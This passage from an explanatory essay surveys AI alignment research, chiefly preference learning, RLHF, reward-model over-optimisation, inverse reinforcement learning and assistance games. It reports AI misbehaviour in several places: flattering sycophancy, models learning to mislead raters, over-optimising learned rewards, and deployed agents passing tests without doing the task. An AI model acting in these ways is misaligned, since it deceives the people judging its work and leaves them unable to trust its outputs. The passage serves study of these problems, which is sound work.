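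The last row is the closest to friendly AI as Yudkowsky described it, and it has the fewest papers. It includes mathematical work on agents that modify themselves, tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as papers on superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence. The first row has the most papers, mainly about classifiers that have to work with messy data. Muehlhauser's 2011 list had a similar imbalance.

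The search rules produced some of this pattern. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noisy data. The review also leaves out online forums, such as LessWrong, and most preprints, where much of the early work on friendly AI appeared. So the order of the rows reflects the indexed literature up to late 2023, and is only indirect evidence of how much effort has gone into each problem.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that it covers far more than threats to human existence. Their sample supports the second point well, even if it is biased, since hundreds of the papers deal with ordinary failures of current systems. If the first point is right, AI researchers might borrow methods that aviation and control engineering have developed over decades. But sharing a concern with those fields doesn't guarantee that their methods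 will work for AI. Engineers use flight simulators because they know fairly well how an aircraft behaves, and there is no equally trusted simulator for an AI more capable than its designers.

They also found a split between proofs and experiments. About 10% of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without testing them. The largest group developed and tested algorithms, but these frequently lacked theoretical guarantees. Someone who wanted a method with both proofs and tests would often have to do new work to connect two existing papers.

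### Who works with whom

The 2014 commenter believed that one research community was overlooking another's work. Studying who works with whom gives a hint about whether this happens, but counting papers by topic can't show it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied AI safety and AI ethics researchers, two groups that both say they want AI to respect human values. The paper associates safety with loss of control, deception and catastrophic failure, and ethics with fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged to belong, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords,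 45.9% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both.

Next they drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set and linked those who had written together. They reported that 83.1% of links stayed within safety or within ethics. There were 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these people had chosen co-authors at random, only about half of the links between them would have stayed within a group.

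The size of the divide depends on how the calculation treated people who had published on both sides, about 51% of the network. The overall figure of 83.1% can be higher than Roytburg and Miller's figures for each group, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. For each link across the divide, there would then be about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group. This leaves no room for links to mixed authors as a third group, so the calculation seems to have either omitted these authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it omitted them, the overall figure describes only the half of the network who had not published on both sides.

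Roytburg and Miller also stressed that the connections between the groups are fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everybody. Their result on reachability is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

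All these figures concern co-authorship. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) mistakenly cites the study as a finding about citation patterns. The difference matters a great deal for the 2014 claim, because people often read and cite work by those they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that co-authorship misses the influence of reading. Finding out whether safety researchers overlook useful papers would require studying citations and looking beyond AI conferences to statistics and economics.

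*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* points out that the word "alignment" covers several distinct technical aims. It recommends that researchers state what they are aligning and how they measure success. This would also help people searching the literature, because a search for "alignment" returns answers to several different questions.

### Whether anyone has checked the findings

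If a search finds a paper on the right question, the next step is to check whether its main claim is true. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no questions, as a pilot for a larger study of at least 30. Four of the papers were about training with human feedback, three about safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness.

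Nine of the ten discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With none in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that cite such a check is 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

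The result is suggestive, but the measure is stricter than it looks. A paper can't cite a replication done after it was published, so the lack of such a citation doesn't mean that nobody checked the work. An outside audit before publication would count, but those are evidently rare. Navaie also scored every paper alone, whereas the full study requires two scorers per paper and a report on how well they agree.

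Borrowed methods may do better in this respect, because a technique that statisticians have used for decades has had more chances to fail than one published last year. This supports the 2014 commenter's approach, but the technique's record comes from its original uses, and a powerful AI may put it under conditions that none of those uses involved.

### Overlooked papers and missing problems

None of these studies tested the commenter's specific claim, but somebody could. They could list papers that seem useful for a stated subproblem, ask people who know the subproblem to judge them without knowing who had cited them, and count how often safety researchers cite the ones that pass. A low count still wouldn't show whether researchers had never seen the papers, as the commenter assumed, or had read them and found that they didn't help, as the first critic in 2014 suspected.

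Searching is much weaker on coverage. There is a way to estimate how many papers a search has missed, which ecologists use for counting fish. Suppose one search finds 100 relevant papers and a second, independent search finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search caught 40% of what the first one found. If it catches 40% of everything, its 80 papers come from a total of about 200. Together the searches found 140, so about 60 are still missing. (If both searchers use the same keywords, they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.)

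The method estimates how many papers searches of this kind could find, but it can't estimate how many parts of friendly AI have no papers at all. The commenter's three-part plan had no step for checking whether the learned goals were good, and a perfect search on each of the three parts would not have revealed that this step was missing.

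## Learning goals from pairwise comparisons: a borrowed method that became standard

One of the two papers the 2014 commenter offered was about learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons, an idea much older than friendly AI. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people choose the option they value most, even if they can't put a number on its value. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*, his paper laid the groundwork for random utility models, which treat the value of an option as partly random because people differ and sometimes change their minds. Planners use these models to predict, for instance, how commuters will travel if a main road closes.

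Most people would struggle to say whether an answer deserves 6.2 or 6.8 out of ten, but they can usually say which of two answers they like better. The difficulty is converting many of these comparisons into scores.

### From judgements to scores

AI developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score *s*, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

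P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if A's score is higher by 2. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

We choose the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which are the scores that minimise the total loss. The loss for one judgement is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, as with Solomonoff's predictor, and the total loss is the sum over all judgements.

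Suppose people judge three answers, A, B and C. They compare A with B four times and choose A three times. They compare B with C four times and choose B three times. If all three answers have the same score, the model gives each judgement a probability of one half, and the total loss is 8 × 0.693, or 5.55. The loss reaches its minimum, 4.50, when the predicted probabilities match the observed shares. This requires a score gap of ln 3, about 1.10, between A and B and the same gap between B and C. Only the gaps matter, so we can set C's score to 0, B's to 1.10 and A's to 2.20. The model now predicts that people would choose A over C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

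This prediction assumes that one scale can describe all three answers. Suppose people then compare A with C four times and choose C three times. Their preferences now run in a circle, and the model fits these choices best when it gives all three answers the same score and therefore predicts 50% for every pair.

A neural network can replace the list of scores. It takes an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it to reduce the same loss. The result is a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI's outputs, including ones nobody has judged.

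### Preference learning before 2017

Academics were already training agents from preferences when the commenter wrote in 2014. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) credited a long line of earlier papers. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published on the subject in 2011 and 2012. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework for "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2012, and a preliminary survey of the field followed in 2013. The commenter's paper may or may not have been part of this literature.

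The early systems were small. Akrour's group worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and on small discrete tasks, and described the agent's behaviour with hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues tested their method on simulated human judgements, and Christiano's team later closely followed their way of asking for comparisons. Christiano's team claimed to have scaled up an existing approach, and two years later the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) described their work in the same way.

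No evidence so far links the 2014 comment to this work. The 2017 paper cites Bostrom and Russell on the danger of misspecified goals, but no LessWrong post. People don't cite everything that influences them, but the academic papers are enough to explain where the method came from.

### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define. Their system ran three processes at once. An agent acted in a simulated world and used reinforcement learning to maximise predicted reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict reward from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and passed its predictions back to the agent. The team assumed a 10% chance that the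 person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The 2017 system would have only partly satisfied the 2014 commenter, who had hoped to avoid reinforcement learning. It used supervised learning to fit the reward function, then reinforcement learning to maximise it.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. On some games the agents did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning or better, but on Qbert the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

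These tasks already had a reward function, so the team could check the results against it. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. For an Atari game, they estimated that the feedback cost about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing $25.

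The team also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training, but the reward function then captured only part of what people wanted, and maximising that part could produce strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

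### InstructGPT

Other researchers had applied the method to summarising text by 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a much broader range of requests. They started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text, which often failed to do what users asked. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and theirs had three steps:

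1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model on them, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The team used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

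A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the reward model had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs to learn from. About 40 contractors ranked the answers.

Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

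Fitting a reward model is a well-posed problem because researchers can hold back some judgements and count how many the model predicts correctly. In one experiment, reward models predicted 72.4% of the judgements of raters who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of the judgements of other raters. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, about 73%.

It is less clear how much this has to do with friendliness. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The raters had not written most of the prompts, so they sometimes had to guess what a user wanted. They also applied different standards at different stages, putting helpfulness first when judging answers for training but truthfulness and harmlessness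 first in the final evaluations.

### Optimising against a learned score

Statisticians developed the Bradley–Terry model to rank a fixed set of options, but an AI in training keeps producing new outputs in search of a higher score. Its outputs therefore become less like the ones people compared. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters, and here the AI's own search causes it. The scorer and planner in the earlier example had the same problem.

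Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang's project instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored its answers.

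They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the gain in true score was close to

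- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the true score start falling sooner. For best-of-*n*, the gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at *d* = α/β. The table shows this pattern for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
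| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing the best of ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus an independent random error, and both the true score and the error follow a bell curve. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for errors that raise the score, so the true score rises by less than the proxy's, but it never falls. If the true score and the error vary equally, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of real improvement. The true score did fall in the experiments, so the proxies must have had worse errors, like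 those that put bad plans at the top of the scorer's ranking.

Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting point, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance from the starting point, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

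Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too. When GPT-4 judged which answers were better, the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

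### How much more data helps

If over-optimisation comes from a lack of data, developers could collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller.

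Suppose the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and in this model every other answer has an average expected score, so the best choice is the top answer among those compared. The expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations, because each new draw is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

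If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The formula also implies that the amount of optimisation should grow with log *M*. If developers optimise less than this, they forgo improvements that their data could support, and if they optimise more, they risk over-optimising.

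Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. Growth in proportion to log *M*, without the square root, fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to √*M* or *M* fitted far worse, so it is fairly safe to say that returns diminish steeply.

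The theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the scores. Christiano's team got better results when they kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed, so a developer who does this may avoid part of the limit. Aouad and colleagues leave that case and tests with human judges to future work.

### Flattery, and raters who cannot tell

More data doesn't help if the raters prefer the wrong thing. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and raters compare an answer that corrects it with one that agrees with it. If they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This difference accurately reflects the raters' choices, but an AI trained to maximise the score will give the agreeable answer every time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

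The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this effect. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, weak optimisation raises the share of flattering answers to 60%. Optimisation five times as strong raises it to 88%, and ten times as strong raises it to 98%.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The *‘preference learning’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists a 2025 evaluation of it by Fanous and colleagues. It also lists a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whose title describes a more serious problem.

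An AI can mislead raters without wanting to. If a rater can't find the fault in a long computer program, the faulty program gets the same rating as a correct one, and may get a higher rating if its explanation is more confident. Training then rewards whatever makes work look good to the rater. Ouyang and colleagues met a mild version of this difficulty when they asked raters whether outputs were potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

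This problem becomes worse as AI improves, so the approval of a rater who has no help can't meet Yudkowsky's standard for friendly AI.

### What pairs cannot reveal

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a single score, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise. But some disagreement has a pattern. For example, people in two towns might rank the same two action films and a comedy. In the first town, people's tastes for the three films are unrelated, and all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank both action films above the comedy and half rank both below it, and each half is evenly split on which action film is better.

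Every pairwise comparison comes out at 50% in both towns, so a researcher with only pairwise data couldn't tell the towns apart. If people choose their favourite of all three films instead, each film gets a third of the votes in the first town, while in the second the comedy gets half and each action film gets a quarter.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues at MIT (2025) proved that this problem is general. They studied a model in which the values people place on options follow a joint bell curve and can be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities. But choices among three options at a time determine the averages and correlations uniquely, apart from changes of scale that don't affect choices.

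Geometry shows why three are enough. A person's choices among three options depend only on the differences between the values they give them, so each person can be represented as a point on a plane. For each pair of options, a line separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Pairwise data give the share of people on each side of each line, while three-way data give the share in each slice. Once the plane is stretched to make the cloud of people round, the shares in the slices determine the angles between the lines, which in turn determine the correlations.

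The team also found an efficient estimation method. The number of three-way rankings it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible rate. But the guarantee is far from practical because it includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on how common each ranking of any three options is. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about 5 billion billion. The method may need far fewer rankings in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

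The experiments tested how well each method predicts which of two options a person prefers from their ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal averages, the three-way method got 79% right, while the standard model and the pairwise version of the correlated model both got 50%. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, the three-way method still beat the pairwise version almost everywhere, but its advantage over the standard model nearly vanished. Their median accuracies were the same, to the nearest percentage point, in 14 of 16 tests, and the three-way method was two points better in one and a point worse in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some options in these data are more popular than others, which the standard model captures well.

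Correlations matter more when choosing a set of options for everyone. For a two-item sushi menu, the standard model picked two kinds of tuna, which mostly please the same people. The three-way model picked one tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike, and more people found their favourite on that menu.

For language models, the result supports collecting different data, or at least using it differently. Ouyang's raters ranked up to nine answers at once, but the loss function used only pairwise comparisons from those rankings. Changing the loss function alone would not be enough, because the method needs many people to rank the same options. Nobody has yet shown that the method improves a language model.

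### Comparisons beside other training signals

Developers still commonly used comparisons in 2026. MIT News described people ranking candidate outputs as a typical part of training a language model. But developers now combine these comparisons with other signals.

A developer can reward a model in mathematics when its final answer matches a known one, and in programming when its code passes a set of tests. Nobody has to judge the work, and the model has no learned score to exploit. But the checks can be incomplete, and some deployed agents have passed tests without doing the task.

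Developers can also write down principles and have an AI apply them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example in which OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 to detect GPT-4 outputs that broke human-written rules. In Constitutional AI, published by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, an AI picks which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its choices train the reward model. The AI replaces the human rater, but the reward model still learns from comparisons, so training can over-optimise its score in the same way.

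Leading developers publish little about how much weight they give each signal. But automatic checks can replace comparisons only where there is a definite right answer, and there is none for whether a reply is tactful or good for the person who asked. Comparisons, by people or by an AI that follows written principles, therefore remain most important for the judgements closest to friendliness.

### What the borrowed method solved

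The 2014 commenter was right that academics had already published something useful about giving a machine goals. The method needed several years of engineering but no philosophical breakthrough, and it made language models noticeably better at doing what people ask. Of the problems on Muehlhauser's 2011 list, it helped with deriving a utility function from what humans want, but not with value extrapolation.

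The method's success also exposed problems that the earlier lists had not stated. Until researchers could fit a reward function to human judgements, they had little reason to ask how hard they could safely optimise it, or how to score answers on which groups of people disagree. Both questions were precise enough for mathematicians and experimenters to make progress, which supports the view that friendly AI can be split into definite problems. But these problems are not independent, because how much optimisation is safe depends on the comparisons used to fit the reward function.

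Learning goals from comparisons is harder when raters can't judge the output. Researchers can test a reward model by counting how many human judgements it predicts, but this test assumes that the judgements are right. If raters misjudge the output, a reward model could predict every judgement and still reward the wrong thing.

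## Inferring values from behaviour: what data cannot settle

A reward model learns from people's judgements of an AI's outputs. People also show what they want through ordinary behaviour, such as what they buy and what they avoid. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of using this evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for the reward function it maximises.

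According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to model how humans and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a goal. A reward function is often much more compact than a list of what to do in every situation. A driver's goal of arriving soon without hitting anything still applies on a road she has never seen, but a record of her steering on other roads is useless there.

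Behaviour never completely determines the reward function. Any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has the same reward, and doubling all the rewards changes no choice. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers mostly assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often. The probability of each choice follows the same formula that is used to turn pairwise comparisons into scores.

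### Learning while working together

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with using IRL to align a robot. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of satisfying her goals. Second, IRL assumes she acts efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are.

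"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game, now known as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot get the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible functions and updates them as it works alongside the human.

In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so without the robot she would make two staples. But a robot that infers her preferences from that choice makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

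By the same calculation, she should teach whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92. An efficient worker would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after an expert's demonstrations. In one case the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the demonstration designed to teach passed through both good areas.

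### One purchase, three explanations

A robot that infers what people want from what they do needs a rule connecting the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what it can learn if nobody supplies that rule. They described a person as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p* that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) equals what the person would do in every situation.

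Suppose a woman with a headache buys a branded painkiller for £5, although a £1 packet with the same ingredient is next to it on the shelf. At least three combinations of what she values and how she chooses would explain the purchase.

| Explanation | Value of brand | Value of cheap packet | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with odd tastes | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
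| Biased, with ordinary tastes | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to the value of whatever costs more, then takes the higher |
| Backwards | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |

An AI that shops for her should buy the brand if the first explanation is right, and the cheap packet if the second or third is. The third explanation has alarming implications when applied to her whole life. She eats when she is hungry and looks before she crosses the road, so if she plans backwards, she must want to go hungry and have accidents. An AI that accepted this explanation would try to make both happen.

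More observations can rule out some explanations of her choice but leave others. If she takes the cheap packet when someone hides the prices, she can't simply like the brand. But she might like it only when she can see that it costs more. To set aside any shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that, even then, every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with some planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces what she does.

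This ambiguity is worse than the older ones. Some of those are harmless, such as doubling all the rewards, and an observer can resolve some others by watching a rational agent in enough environments. More observation can't resolve this one. Armstrong and Mindermann also applied an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI could do without knowing the true reward function. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

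### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, much as Solomonoff weighted his hypotheses. Their argument has four steps.

1. A short program can run any planner on its reward function and so produce the person's behaviour. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
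2. Some absurd pairs take only a few more lines than the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always produces what she does. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A reasonable pair also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad each one is. It probably contains a lot of information that her behaviour alone does not, so it is more complex.

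The second absurd pair implies that she has never made a mistake, so an AI that adopted it could copy her but not help her do better.

In an invented example, describing her behaviour might take 1,000,000 bits, describing an absurd pair 1,000,100 bits, and describing a reasonable pair 1,010,000 bits. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the absurd pair gets 2^9,900 times the weight of the reasonable one.

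Armstrong and Mindermann call the fourth step a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to get such details right. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. This failure supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

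If a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour, they still fit it when the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning. Engineers do something similar when they write a program to minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and neither version is much longer than the other. But an AI that mistook the costs for rewards would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

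This result shows only that the two lengths differ by a modest constant, and even a small difference can matter. If the reversal adds ten bits, the weighting above favours the original by 1,024 to 1. But the true pair may not be the shorter one, because which is shorter depends on the programming language, and the absurd pairs would probably be shorter than both.

### Biases, modest assumptions and speech

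The usual assumption of noisy rationality rules out the absurd pairs, but it can make a wrong estimate look certain. If the woman buys the brand nine times out of ten, the standard formula gives the brand the higher value, and watching her for another year would only make the estimate more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that if people don't decide as the model assumes, the reward function it recovers need not be theirs.

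*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and describes two ways to improve them. Researchers can add known biases by hand, or try to learn the planner from data. Adding biases helps. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit models of human irrationality improved estimates of what people want. But a list of biases may leave out an important one. The theorem also applies to learning biases from data, unless researchers know the goal in some cases or assume something about people's errors.

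Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to find a minimal set of assumptions that would let data settle the rest. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include views about what counts as approximately rational. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. This is a good reason to think the problem has a usable solution, but not that the solution is easy to write down.

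We could also ask the woman. If she says she thought the brand was stronger, most of us would conclude that she made a mistake. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another kind of behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own values would also misreport them. To learn from her answer, the AI has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows something about her own reasons. It would be odd to reject that assumption, but people's reports about their values vary with details as small as the order of the questions.

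### What an observer can recover under stated assumptions

Newer theorems show how much can be inferred under particular assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. In one model, the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn the best choice by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can reliably recover the values of all the options, because someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether she prefers comedies to westerns. The observer would then not know which of those to suggest if no thrillers were available.

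In their other model, the person learns the true values but her choices stay noisy. If she eventually chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, an observer who knows how noisy she is can work out the gaps in value between all three. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the values, except for their overall level. Her errors are informative because the model specifies how she makes them, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be inferred from behaviour.

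People also act on beliefs that an observer can't see. The woman in the shop may have ordinary tastes and reason soundly but believe something false about the cheap packet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of partial identifiability from rewards to an agent's model of the world. Partial identifiability means that data narrow down an answer without fixing it.

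A wrong assumption can even prevent a person from correcting a robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a game in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks left, shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. An IRL robot calculates that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted B would do it half the time. It therefore updates its probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

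If *b* is 0.2, the new probability is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes B. No move gets her shape A if the robot's initial probability for B is above two thirds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have started on top, so a block at the side signals A, and the robot's probability for A approaches 1. They prove that this is optimal only for games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Some earlier researchers worried that such a robot would do badly with people who don't mean to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do. However, they tested it only on the block example, without human users.

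### Assistance games in Minecraft

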